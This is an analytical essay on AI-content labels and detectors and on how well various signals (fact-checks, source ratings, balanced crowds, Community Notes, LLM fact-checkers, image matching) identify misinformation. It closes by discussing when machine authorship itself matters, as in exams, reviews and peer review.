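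The scans may also become less informative over time. Mor Naaman, a researcher quoted by The Next Web, called detection a losing battle because writers will scan their work too and find ways around the detector. Substack lets writers scan their drafts, which helps honest writers check for false flags but also lets someone passing off a chatbot's work revise the text until the score falls.

All these objections concern authorship, which Substack set out to protect. The scans do very little against misinformation. If an author invents medical statistics without using AI, the scans will rate the newsletter as fully human, and some readers may take that as a recommendation. Agents of Influence notes that Substack enforces this norm about authorship but does comparatively little about accuracy.

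Many readers welcomed the scans, and Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) quotes Spero's argument for them: "If you're not going to bother writing your newsletter, why should I read it?" That question is reasonable for someone paying for one person's thoughts, but less relevant to a reader who wants to know whether a vaccine is safe.

### Does AI text spread less in practice?

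A written policy doesn't show what happens to AI content once it is online. The best evidence comes from LinkedIn, where AI posts get slightly more engagement. In *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) studied 995,629 public posts by 420,288 authors, published between June 2025 and February 2026. They scored each post from 0 (human) to 1 (AI) with the free detector EditLens, and compared posts by the same author so that differences in popularity between authors wouldn't affect the result.

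Each increase of 0.1 in a post's AI score went with 1.5% more reactions and comments, a small effect. The average score rose from 0.39 in posts from before ChatGPT to 0.50 in the recent ones, which corresponds to about 1.7% more engagement, or roughly one extra reaction on a typical post with 66.

The association between AI scores and engagement comes almost entirely from the form of the posts. AI-assisted posts were longer, more often asked readers to comment or follow, and contained fewer links. Ten such features accounted for 92% of the association, and length alone for 60%. Longer posts by the same author got more responses whether or not the author used AI.

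Among the fifth of authors who used the most AI, 12% of posts had a link, compared with 33% among the fifth who used the least. This is worrying because, although some links are advertising, others are sources that let readers check a claim.

As a limitation, Wu and colleagues note that authors who care more about a post may also be more likely to use AI on it. The detector is also noisy on this kind of writing. It put only 42% of the posts from before ChatGPT in its most human class, so a high score may partly reflect polished, formulaic prose. The data don't include how many people saw each post, so they can't show whether LinkedIn's ranking system favours AI posts or readers respond to them more.

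The evidence on search engines is indirect. He and Govindan found a smaller share of mostly machine-written sites in Bing's results for how-to questions than in their sample of the web. This could mean that search engines filter some of these sites out, but the samples come from different years and the web sample covers every subject. AI text is also rarer on well-connected sites, so a search engine that rewards links from other sites would tend to show less of it without checking who wrote a page. A direct test would track how human-written and AI-written pages of similar quality on the same topic rank in search, and how often AI answers cite them.

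### What labels do to belief

Labels reverse the small advantage that unlabelled AI text seems to have. In experiments by Altay and Gilardi, labelling a headline as AI-generated reduced its credibility even when a person had written it, by about a third as much as labelling it false. Participants seem to have assumed that "AI-generated" meant no person had supervised the writing. Wu and colleagues cite other experiments with similar results, in which AI labels reduced engagement with TikTok posts and people preferred artworks they thought a human had made to the same works labelled as AI-made.

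Whether a drop in belief is good depends on which items it affects. Researchers call the gap between people's belief in true items and their belief in false ones "discernment". The invented figures below show the share of people who believe a headline.

| | True headlines | False headlines | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Label that lowers belief in everything | 55% | 25% | 30 points |
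| Label that improves discernment | 60% | 20% | 40 points |

The label in the second row makes people more sceptical but no better at telling true from false. AI labels had roughly this effect in Altay and Gilardi's experiments. Testing only false headlines would make both labels look helpful, because it would not show the drop in belief in true ones.

A uniform drop can still be useful if most of the labelled items are false. Suppose a label lowers belief by d points on every item, and a share f of the labelled items is false. Readers make d × f more correct judgments by doubting false items, and d × (1 − f) more mistakes by doubting true ones. The net change is:

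d × (2f − 1)

This is positive only if f, the share of labeled posts that are false, is more than half. Suppose a platform labels 1,000 AI posts, of which 30 are false, and the label lowers belief by 5 points. If one person reads each post, the label stops one or two people from believing something false and makes about 49 people doubt something true. Believing a falsehood may be worse than doubting a truth, but even if it is ten times as bad, the label does more good than harm only when f is above 1/11 (about 9%), three times the share in this example.

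By the same reasoning, a label limited to deceptive content does much better. For posts that meet Meta's "High Risk" test, f should be close to 1, so even an indiscriminate drop in belief is almost entirely a gain. But a person has to review each post, which explains why so few get the label.

### What people infer from a missing label

Viewers who know that a platform labels AI content may assume that its unlabelled posts are real. The study of AI image labels reported in *Unspectacular Feed* found a similar effect for false claims shown with human-made pictures. How much trust an unlabelled post deserves depends on how thoroughly the platform applies its labels and on who avoids them.

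In a hypothetical set of 1,000 realistic videos, 300 are made with AI and 700 are real. Sixty of the AI videos are deceptive, and 70 of the real ones have a false caption. If labels depend on disclosure, we might assume that half of the 240 harmless AI videos get a label but only 3 of the 60 deceptive ones do.

| | Labelled videos | Deceptive among labelled | Deceptive among unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
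| Labels depend on disclosure | 123 | 3 (2.4%) | 127 of 877 (14.5%) |
| Platform labels all AI videos | 300 | 60 (20%) | 70 of 700 (10%) |

In this invented example, when labels depend on disclosure, an unlabelled video is six times as likely to be deceptive as a labelled one. Viewers who distrust labelled videos and trust the rest are therefore trusting the riskier group. If the platform finds and labels every AI video, labelled videos are more likely to be deceptive, though 10% of unlabelled videos still mislead. The Oversight Board's complaint about patchy labelling matters because labels that miss most deceptive videos can do more harm than no labels.

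Meta's newest rule, which limits the reach of realistic AI media without a label, should push more people to disclose. Someone like the owner of the fake Haifa page has the least reason to comply, because an honest label would spoil the deception. Meta can limit such videos only if it detects them. Detection also produces errors, and people need a way to correct them. Of the 13 platforms that Gao and colleagues found labelling AI content on their own initiative, only Pinterest and Vimeo described a way for users to appeal a mistaken label.

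### The case for labels

Labels can be worth having even when they don't improve discernment, because people care about more than accuracy. Someone who buys a painting or subscribes to a newsletter may want to know who made it, just as a shopper may want to know where a shirt comes from, and withholding that information because buyers might react "wrongly" is paternalistic. According to Gao and colleagues, DeviantArt, Pixiv and Medium asked for disclosure so that users could tell machine-made work from human work.

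The case for AI labels is stronger for realistic images and video, because viewers treat them as evidence. The Oversight Board describes a video of the attack on Evin Prison in Tehran that Israel's foreign minister shared during the same war. According to later forensic analysis, the video was probably AI-made, although the attack did happen. A "false" label would have wrongly suggested that there was no attack. With an AI label, viewers would have known that the attack was real but the video was not.

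Platforms can also disclose AI use without demoting posts, and both Meta's labels and Substack's scans were set up that way. But if labelled posts get fewer likes, and a platform ranks posts partly by likes, labelled posts will reach fewer people even though no rule demotes them. A platform that wants its labels to be neutral could check for this effect and correct its ranking.

More detailed wording could help too. Much of the penalty in Altay and Gilardi's experiments came from readers assuming that no human had supervised the AI, so a label such as "translated with AI, checked by the author" might carry a smaller penalty than "AI-generated". Substack's "How I make this" statement allows this kind of detail, but Meta's "AI Info" label doesn't. Researchers could test this by showing people the same true and false posts with a bare AI label, a detailed one or none, and measuring discernment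 as well as average belief.

### Labelling laws

Gao and colleagues surveyed the law in 2025 and found that only China had nationwide rules requiring labels on all kinds of AI content shared publicly online. Those rules took effect on September 1, 2025. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also requires companies to label generative AI output. The United States has no comparable federal law. Its Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish deepfake sexual images of people without their consent, but it doesn't require labels.

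The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to add machine-readable marks to their output. It also requires those who use the technology to disclose deepfakes and AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Act set these duties to begin on August 2, 2026, though the European Commission later proposed giving existing systems more time to add the marks. Text is exempt from disclosure if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it, so the disclosure rule for text does not depend on origin alone.

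China and the EU both put much of the burden on companies that make AI tools, which are easier to regulate than millions of anonymous users. But not every tool adds the metadata that platforms look for, and the Oversight Board notes that users can easily strip it from a file before posting. People who obey the law therefore lose credibility because their content is labeled, while propagandists who remove the metadata avoid the label unless the platform detects the AI content some other way.

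## Which signals track misinformation better?

Even a perfect AI filter would miss most misinformation, so moderators who want to reduce it need other signals. A good signal matches the verdicts of people who have checked the claim, covers much of the misinformation in circulation, works before most readers have seen the item, and is hard to fake.

### How far fact-checkers agree with each other

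Fact-checkers' verdicts are the usual standard, but fact-checkers often disagree. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) had three professional fact-checkers research each of 207 articles. Facebook's software had selected the articles because they were widely shared, likely to be false, or about civic or health topics. The fact-checkers' accuracy ratings had an average correlation of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. All three gave the same verdict (true, misleading, false or can't tell) on 49% of the articles, and all three gave different verdicts on 9%. The correlation was lower for political articles (0.56) than for the others (0.69).

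Allen and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which the ratings of FactCheck.org and PolitiFact, two American fact-checking organisations, correlated at 0.66, and another in which the figure was as low as 0.47. A signal that correlates with fact-checkers at about 0.6 therefore does roughly as well as another fact-checker would. Fetzer (2023), in *Fact checkers tend to agree on validity of news claims, researchers say*, reports a more favourable result, with Penn State University researchers finding that four fact-checking organisations generally agreed.

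### The source's record

The quickest way to judge an article is by its publisher. Several organisations rate news sites for reliability. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of ratings and found correlations between pairs of sets ranging from 0.32 to 0.86. The researchers then estimated the missing ratings and combined five of the sets into one score from 0 to 1 for 11,520 sites. Reuters scores 1.00, the New York Times 0.86, Fox News 0.53 and Infowars 0.05.

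The sets of ratings agree more closely on how sites rank than on which score marks a site as unreliable. Many studies treat sites scoring below 0.60 as unreliable. That cut-off would classify 80% of the sites in one set that way and 29% of those in another, partly because the sets cover different sites.

A moderator also has to judge individual articles rather than whole sites. Lin and colleagues point out that poor sites often reprint accurate stories from news agencies, and that the quality of articles on good sites varies too. In the experiment by Allen and colleagues, half of the ordinary people who rated the articles saw the publisher's name, which raised the correlation between their ratings and the fact-checkers' by only 0.03 to 0.06.

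Ratings exist for a wide range of news sites. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* cover 24,000 sites in more than 100 countries. NewsGuard, which sells its *News Reliability Ratings*, says they cover publishers that account for over 95% of online engagement with news. But a lot of misinformation doesn't link to a news site. About 71% of the misleading posts that Drolsbach and colleagues studied contained an image or video, and site ratings can't be applied to a picture uploaded from a phone. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* used site ratings to compare seven platforms but had to leave out YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Facebook.

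The main advantage of a source rating is speed, because the rating exists before the article does. Its main weakness is that anyone can register a new site, which starts unrated. A platform could treat every unrated site as suspect, but that would penalize honest new sites.

The record of the person sharing an article may be more useful. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, followed 664,391 registered US voters during the 2020 election and found that 2,107 of them (0.3%) shared 80% of the fake news. Sharing of other political news was also concentrated, but much less so, with 11,199 people accounting for 80% of it. Fake news sharing was even more concentrated in the 2016 election, when 0.1% of users accounted for nearly 80% of shares of fake news sources (Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues, 2019, *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S.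 presidential election*).

In *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter*, DeVerna, Aiyappa and colleagues (2024) used simple measures of past sharing to predict, several months ahead, which accounts would be the worst spreaders. Many belonged to pundits, influencers or media outlets with large followings. If a platform limits an account's reach, its owner can open a new one but has to find an audience again.

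The supersharers of 2020 did not seem to be automated. A search for bots would probably have missed them, and an AI detector would not have helped moderators assess articles that people wrote and other people shared.

### Ratings by small, balanced crowds

Allen and colleagues tested whether ordinary people could do the fact-checkers' job. They recruited 1,128 Americans online, and each person rated 20 of the 207 articles from the headline and opening lines, without doing any research. The researchers then averaged the ratings of groups with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

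When raters saw the publisher's name, the average rating from a crowd of eight correlated with the fact-checkers' ratings at 0.58, which is not significantly worse than the 0.62 correlation between the fact-checkers themselves. A crowd of 22 reached 0.66. Individual raters make many mistakes, but the mistakes differ from person to person and partly cancel out in the average.

A crowd of 26 distinguished true articles from untrue ones with an AUROC of 0.86, where 0.5 is chance. The figure was at least 0.90 for articles on which all three fact-checkers agreed, and between 0.74 and 0.78 for those on which they disagreed. If each rating takes half a minute, 26 ratings take 13 minutes in total, far less than researching the article would.

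The method is hard to game when the platform chooses the raters at random, because an organised group can't volunteer. A button for reporting false news is easier to abuse, since campaigners can use it together against an accurate story they dislike.

A crowd that reads only a headline judges whether the claim is plausible, so it will tend to misjudge surprising truths and falsehoods that sound ordinary. The study also covered only American news articles, so its results may not apply to videos or to countries with several political camps.

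### How Community Notes measures agreement

Community Notes is a crowdsourced system on a live platform in which volunteers rate notes that others propose. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reports that X (then Twitter) first used majority rule, then switched in March 2022 to a "bridging" algorithm, which looks for agreement between people who usually disagree.

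Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, explains the core of the calculation. A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The algorithm predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as:

r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the overall average, iᵤ is how generous the user is, and iₙ is how helpful the note is. fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the user and the note on a scale that the algorithm works out from past ratings. On X, the two ends of the scale correspond closely to the political left and right. To appear under a post, a note needs an iₙ of at least 0.40 and an fₙ between −0.5 and 0.5, and it must also pass some smaller tests.

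Suppose μ + iᵤ is 0.3 for everyone, right-leaning users have an fᵤ of 0.8 and left-leaning users have an fᵤ of −0.8. If both groups rate a note helpful, the formula fits when iₙ = 0.7 and fₙ = 0, so the note qualifies. If only the right-leaning users find it helpful, the formula fits when iₙ = 0.2 and fₙ = 0.625, so the note fails both tests. It would fail even if nine out of ten raters were right-leaning, whereas majority rule would publish it with 90% support.

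This example leaves out a penalty for having few ratings. With k ratings, the score is roughly:

iₙ = r̄ × k / (k + 8.97)

where r̄ is the average of what remains of each rating after subtracting the other terms. A note with an r̄ of 0.7 needs 12 ratings to reach 0.40, but one with an r̄ of 0.5 needs 36. The penalty stops a handful of friends from publishing a note. It also holds back good notes that few people see. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that met the other core conditions and found that about a third had good enough ratings and simply needed more of them. Many will never get them, because 44% of the older notes in that group received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

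### How well Community Notes works

The Community Notes that appear on posts are usually accurate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that judged 97% of them entirely accurate, and evidence that reposts of a misleading post drop by 46% once it has a note.

Most proposed Community Notes never appear on X. Of 857,256 notes that people and AI systems wrote between November 2025 and August 2026, X published 91,670, or 10.7%. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* cites a figure of 8.3% for 2021 to January 2025. It also cites a study of misleading posts with accurate proposed notes, which found that X never showed the note to users in 74% of cases. Some published notes later disappear because they can lose their status when new ratings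 arrive, as *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains.

The notes that do appear are late. The studies the Oversight Board cites put the average delay at 26 and 65.7 hours. Laprevotte reports that notes have historically become visible after about 80% of a post's engagement has happened. If a note cuts the remaining sharing by 46%, it prevents only about 9% of the post's total sharing.

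Professional fact-checkers cover many posts that get no note. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) looked up posts that the news agency AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025. On X, 20.5% had a note. On Instagram, which uses Meta's version of the system, only 3.0% did, and the posts without one included false claims about children's vaccines. Assuming that the AFP-checked posts spread like the others, combining the 20.5% with the 9% above suggests that notes prevented about 2% of their sharing on X.

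Meta replied that its notes now cover twice as many posts a day as its American fact-checking programme did, and that its system is still new. Both claims can be true, because volunteers choose different targets, as Mantzarlis (2026) found for the 2026 US midterms in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*. Participation may also be thin. Mündges (2026) calculates in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that Meta's 1.4 million contributors have produced about 0.036 published notes each.

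Part of the gap comes from the method itself. A plainly false claim can still divide raters along party lines, and then they won't agree on any note. *Community Notes* (2025), a paper on how volunteers in different languages depend on fact-checkers, raises this concern about verifiable but contentious claims. A false claim about a sports result is likely to get a note, while one about election fraud may not, even though the election claim probably matters more.

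Organised raters can also block notes. Laprevotte found in tests of the current system that one established account could suppress 24.4% of the notes it targeted, and five together could force through 4.0%. Laprevotte proposes also publishing any note whose ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of five notes that X has already published. On past data, this would have added 35,945 notes of roughly the same quality as those that only X's system published. One account could then have suppressed only 5.6% of its targets, but five could have forced through 17.7%.

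### Checking claims with language models

Language models can check far more claims than people can, without waiting for volunteers. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to give each of 6,137 claims one of PolitiFact's six verdicts, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They measured agreement with PolitiFact using macro F1, which combines recall and positive predictive value for each verdict and averages the results, with 1 as a perfect score.

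On their own, standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Built-in reasoning barely improved scores, and web search improved them moderately. Giving the models summaries of PolitiFact articles raised the best score to 0.90.

The 0.90 score is less impressive than it looks, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The test mostly shows that a model can find the right article and copy its conclusion, which helps with false claims that recur but not with new ones. The low scores are out of date, because the models were from early 2025 or before and models have improved greatly since. The six-step scale also lowers scores by counting "Mostly True" instead of "True" as an error.

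A live test gives a better idea of what recent models can do. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran an AI system that searched the web and wrote 1,614 Community Notes on X, each labelled as AI-written. They compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings by 42,521 people. Raters near the political centre scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher than the human notes. The advantage was smaller among strongly partisan raters, especially on the right, and small or absent on posts about AI-generated content.

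X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones, because the AI notes arrived later and received fewer ratings. Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored 0.21 and the human ones 0.18.

AI writers have since become the main source of notes. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at X, report that the number of notes shown each day rose by 86% in the year or so after X admitted AI writers in September 2025. In June 2026, X's own AI writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown, while its notes received 22% of the ratings. On posts where someone else also proposed a note, the AI writer proposed its note first 60% of the time. If X removed notes because AI wrote them, it would delete more than half of the notes it shows.

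Raters judge whether a note is helpful, which is close to judging accuracy but not the same, and Miller and colleagues did not separately check the facts in these notes. Their system learns from what raters liked before and skips posts that seem unlikely to get an approved note. In X's largest feed of candidate posts, the system considered 73% of human-corrected posts without this filter and 56% with it. The filter probably also makes the system less likely to address contentious falsehoods, which the bridging algorithm already tends to miss. When one system writes half the notes, its consistent mistakes can spread widely unless raters notice them.

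### Wording, spread and reused pictures

Outraged or hostile wording is a convenient signal because a computer can measure it immediately. DeVerna, Aiyappa and colleagues found that the worst spreaders of low-credibility content used more toxic language than other people who shared it. In Drolsbach and colleagues' data, about 71% of the misleading posts had a negative tone.

Tone is still a poor filter, because true news is often negative too. Suppose 2% of all posts are misleading and half of the accurate ones are negative. Only about 1 in 35 negative posts would be misleading, compared with 1 in 50 posts overall. A filter on tone would mostly hide accurate reports of wars and crimes. A liar could also evade it by asking a chatbot to make a post sound calmer.

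Once a moderator knows how widely a story has spread, the pattern of retweets adds almost nothing to help tell whether it is false. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) studied about 126,000 stories on Twitter that fact-checkers had judged true or false, and found that the false ones reached more people, faster, and travelled through longer chains of retweets. Juul and Ugander (2021) reanalysed the data and found that false stories were more contagious, but the differences in the shape of the chains almost disappeared when they compared true and false stories that had reached the same number of people.

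Popularity alone is also a poor signal. *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* compared articles from low-credibility sources with articles by fact-checkers and found their popularity almost indistinguishable. Signals based on spread are available only after content has spread. They are more useful for deciding what to check next than for deciding what is false.

An earlier copy of a picture is much better evidence of misinformation than signs of AI involvement, because most misleading images and videos on X are authentic material in a false context. Software that finds older copies can show that a photograph presented as today's flood is ten years old. It could in principle catch several times as many misleading pictures as an AI detector, and readers can check a match for themselves.

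A match doesn't prove deception, because newspapers often illustrate stories with archive photographs. Someone still has to compare the caption with the original. X's AI writer automates part of this. When a note claims that a picture is out of context, a separate check rejects the note unless screenshots of the cited source show exactly the same picture. Image matching finds nothing if no one has posted the picture before, and cropping or mirroring can hide a match.

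### How polished writing lost its value

Editors and reviewers used to have some reason to trust a well-written paper, because fluent prose took time and careful authors were more likely to spend it. Kusumegi and colleagues found that this relationship has reversed for AI-assisted preprints.

Suppose there are 100 careful papers and 100 careless ones, and that 70 of the careful papers and 30 of the careless ones are polished. Then 70% of polished papers are careful. Now suppose a free model becomes available that can polish any paper, and 80% of the authors with rough papers use it. This leaves 94 careful papers and 86 careless ones polished, so the share of polished papers that are careful falls to 52%, and polish is almost useless as a sign of care. If 90% of the careless authors with rough papers use the model, but only half of the careful ones do, the share falls to 48%, and polish becomes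 slight evidence of carelessness.

A signal can stop tracking accuracy if inaccurate authors can produce it as easily as accurate ones. Calm wording is already that easy to produce, and human-sounding prose is becoming so because of humanizers, tools that rewrite machine-generated text to sound human. A publisher's record is harder to fake because building one takes years of mostly accurate work, though a dishonest buyer can still acquire a respected site.

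### What accuracy-based rules miss and what they cost

Accurate stories can mislead more people than false ones. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) used experiments, crowd ratings and machine learning to estimate how 13,206 links about vaccines affected the vaccination intentions of about 233 million US Facebook users. They estimated that vaccine-sceptical stories that fact-checkers had not flagged lowered intentions 46 times as much in total as flagged falsehoods did. Flagged stories lowered intentions more per view, but few people saw them. Nearly 55 million people saw one accurate Chicago Tribune article about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination.

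A fact-checker who looked only for false statements would have passed that Tribune article. An AI detector would have passed it too, as would a source filter, because the Tribune scores 0.87 in the combined ratings of Lin and colleagues. The harm came from what readers inferred about the risk, and removing an accurate report of a death would be hard to defend.

The figure of 46 is an estimate of intentions, not of skipped vaccinations. It may also understate what fact-checking achieves, because Facebook was reducing the reach of flagged stories at the time, which is partly why few people saw them. A better response to the Tribune article would have been to add how rare such deaths are. Community Notes contributors can add such context to a post that contains no false statement, but the note needs agreement from both sides, which was scarce on this subject.

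Fact-checks are also slow. Laprevotte cites a study of the 2022 US midterms in which the typical fact-check came out four days after a misleading story first appeared. AI writers can shorten the delay, and software can match a repeated claim to an existing fact-check in seconds. Neither solves the problem of new claims about events that reporters haven't yet investigated.

Allen and colleagues cite a survey in which 70% of Republicans and half of all Americans said that fact-checkers are biased. In their own experiment, people who preferred the Democratic Party agreed with the fact-checkers more than people who preferred the Republican Party did. This could mean that the fact-checkers were biased, or that Democratic supporters were better at spotting falsehoods, at least in this set of articles. A crowd with equal numbers from each party reached similar conclusions to the fact-checkers, which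 partly answers the charge of bias. It doesn't settle the matter for people who believe that the crowd shares the fact-checkers' errors.

Crowds still need professional fact-checkers. The Oversight Board says fact-checkers are among the sources that volunteers cite most in X's Community Notes, so cutting their funding would also weaken the notes. After Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries in September 2026, the Board urged the company to keep professional fact-checking alongside them, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

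Warnings on some false stories can make the rest look true, because readers may assume that someone has checked every story without a warning. Allen and colleagues call this the implied truth effect. How much it matters depends on the share of false stories that get warnings. Suppose a warning lowers belief in a false story by 15 points, and the presence of warnings raises belief in each unmarked false story by 1 point. If a platform warns about 20 of 100 false stories, belief falls by a total of 300 points for the marked stories and rises by 80 for the others. If it warns about only 3, the coverage Mantzarlis found on Instagram, belief falls by 45 points and rises by 97, so overall belief in false stories increases.

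The 15 and the 1 are invented numbers. Readers of a feed with very few warnings may not draw any conclusion from a missing warning. A platform can weaken the effect by marking some stories as checked and accurate, so that an unmarked story looks unchecked instead of approved. Reducing the reach of false stories without a visible label avoids the problem, but readers never see the correction. AI labels can create a similar false confidence in unlabelled posts, and they cover far fewer of the false ones.

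The table compares these signals with machine involvement. Most of the studies used different material, so the figures are only a rough guide.

| Signal | Agreement with fact-checkers | How much misinformation it reaches | Speed | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professional fact-check | 0.62 correlation between fact-checkers | A small share of claims | About four days in one study | Hard, except by omitting context |
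| Source ratings | Rating sets correlate at 0.32 to 0.86; weaker for single articles | Posts that link to a rated site | Immediate | Open a new site |
| Sharer's record | Not measured claim by claim | 0.3% of one group of voters shared 80% of its fake news | Immediate | Open a new account |
| Balanced crowd of 26 | AUROC of 0.86 | Any item the platform sends to raters | Probably minutes to hours | Hard if the platform picks the raters |
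| Community Notes | 97% of vaccine notes entirely accurate | 20.5% of AFP-checked posts on X, 3.0% on Instagram | 26 hours or more on average, in older data | Organised raters can block notes |
| Language models | Macro F1 of 0.1 to 0.3 for old models, 0.90 with PolitiFact's verdicts supplied | Potentially most written claims | Probably minutes | Use vague or technically true claims |
| Negative wording | Weak | 71% of noted posts, along with much true news | Immediate | Rewrite in a calm tone |
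| Spread pattern | Almost nothing beyond the size of the spread | Only items that have already spread | Late | Buy or coordinate shares |
| Earlier copy of a picture | Strong once someone compares the captions | Up to 60% of misleading images and 76% of videos on X | Seconds, if a copy is on record | Crop, mirror or use a new picture |
| Machine involvement | Unknown, and probably weak for text | 7% of noted posts, 16% of misleading images in a newer count | Seconds | Use a humanizer or remove the metadata |

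## When is machine involvement itself the right thing to police?

Machine involvement is a poor sign of misinformation, but people don't always value content for its accuracy. An examiner already knows the answer and wants to find out whether the student does. Someone choosing a hotel wants to hear from a person who has stayed there. A volunteer sorting hundreds of submissions may object to machine text even when it is accurate, because there is more of it than anyone can check.

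### Work as evidence of a skill

Examiners use essays to judge whether students have mastered a subject. Suppose half of a class have mastered it, and 80% of them write a good essay unaided, compared with 20% of the others. A good essay then raises the chance that its writer has mastered the subject from 50% to 80%. If three in ten of the students who haven't mastered it hand in a good essay by a chatbot, that chance drops to about 65%. If every student gets a good essay from a chatbot, a good essay is no evidence of mastery, even if every sentence in it is true.

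This argument doesn't weaken as models improve, unlike arguments about accuracy. The harm also reaches students who followed the rules, because their good essays now count for less.

But the argument only justifies forbidding help that supplies the skill being tested. Software that corrects a student's spelling undermines a test of written English but not a history exam. An examiner who can supervise the work doesn't need to infer from its wording whether a machine helped, which avoids misconduct cases where a detector's score is the only evidence.

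The argument applies to some research too. ICLR, one of the three largest machine learning conferences, says one purpose of peer review is to help institutions allocate jobs, tenure and grants. A hiring committee that treats papers as evidence of ability has the same reason as an examiner to care who did the work, while an engineer who wants to use the result does not.

### A person's own experience or judgment

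A review that says the soup was cold is useful because someone tasted the soup. If a model makes up the same sentence, it can be true only by luck. This is the case for policing machine involvement in testimony, but it doesn't apply when a diner uses a model only for help with the language. Yelp's ban on using a chatbot even to revise a review is therefore broader than this argument justifies. A person paid to write a fake review hasn't tasted the soup either, so proof of a booking would be a better test than a detector.

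Survey answers are a clearer case. If 50% of people support a policy, but a fifth of respondents let a chatbot answer and 70% of its answers are yes, the survey result will be 54%. That error is larger than the usual margin of about 3 points for 1,000 respondents, and recruiting more people won't reduce it. In a witness statement, a model that changes "I think the car was dark" to "the car was dark" removes the witness's doubt, which a court needs to know about.

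In peer review, ICLR separates a paper's correctness, which it calls mostly objective, from its significance, which depends on the taste of a research community. A machine can help check correctness, but significance is a question of what experts think, and a model can only guess at that.

Reviewers who secretly let a model judge papers for them also make a panel less useful, even if the model is more accurate than they are. Suppose three reviewers each judge a paper correctly 75% of the time and make independent errors. Their majority is right 84% of the time. If all three instead submit the verdict of the same model, which is right 80% of the time, the panel's accuracy falls to 80%. A panel of two human reviews and one openly labelled model review would be right 86% of the time. The problem in this example is therefore concealment, since an editor who knew that all three verdicts came from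 one model would count them once.

Some machine reviews have also been bad. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* describes a reviewer of an ICLR 2026 paper who complained of "too much empty space", probably because the model could not read the figures. Another reviewer said information was missing when it was in the paper. Pangram classified 15,899 of that year's ICLR reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated.

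ICLR's 2027 *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* fits the argument from judgment well. Reviewers may use AI to edit or generate text, but they must then also submit the assessment they wrote themselves and their exchanges with the model. A substantial mismatch between their own assessment and the review counts as misrepresentation. The organisers say they are "much more interested in your unedited thoughts". A reviewer could still use AI to generate the "original" assessment, which the policy forbids but ICLR can't easily detect.

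Authors also have a reason to object that is unrelated to the quality of the review. They submit unpublished work in confidence, and some don't want reviewers to paste it into a chatbot. The *LLM Policy* of ICML, another of the three large conferences, lists respecting those authors as one of its aims.

### Cheap to write, costly to check

Before generative AI, the effort of writing a paper discouraged people from submitting weak ones. A rough rule is that an author submits when:

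p × V > w

Here p is the chance of acceptance, V is what an acceptance is worth to the author in hours of work, and w is the hours the paper takes to write. If a weak paper has a 5% chance and an acceptance is worth 400 hours, the expected gain is 20 hours. An author who needs 100 hours to write the paper won't bother, but one who needs only 5 hours with a model will.

That decision leaves out the reviewers' time. According to ICLR (2026), its reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews for 19,525 submissions, or about four per submission. If a review takes 3 hours, a paper that takes its author 5 hours takes reviewers 12 hours. A thousand such papers take 12,000 hours to review, and about 50 are accepted.

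This is a reason to care about machine-made papers whether or not they are false. But a low w causes the problem, and machine involvement is only a sign of it. A careful author who uses a model to cut the writing from 100 hours to 60 still spends more time on the paper than its reviewers will.

The volume is a real problem, though. CERN Courier (2026) reports that the number of submissions the preprint archive arXiv holds for a closer look has risen even faster than its rejection rate. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, says this puts "a major strain" on staff and volunteer moderators.

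### Would caps, fees or audits do the same job?

A submission fee adds a cost F, so the author submits only when p × V > w + F. In the example, any fee worth more than 15 hours of the author's time keeps out the weak paper. A strong paper with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected gain of 160 hours, so its author would still write it by hand and submit it if the fee was worth less than 60 hours. This works without checking whether a model was involved. But people pay fees in money, and at $30 an hour, 15 hours is $450, which a company could easily afford but a student in a poor country could not. Refunding the fee for papers that pass a first reading would help, but the student would still need the money up front.

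Instead of charging money, conferences can require authors to review. Under ICLR's rules for 2027, at least one author of each paper must register to review at least three other papers, unless none of the authors has the experience. This nearly replaces the four reviews each paper uses. But it only works if authors do the reviews themselves, because someone who generated a paper with AI can generate the reviews too.

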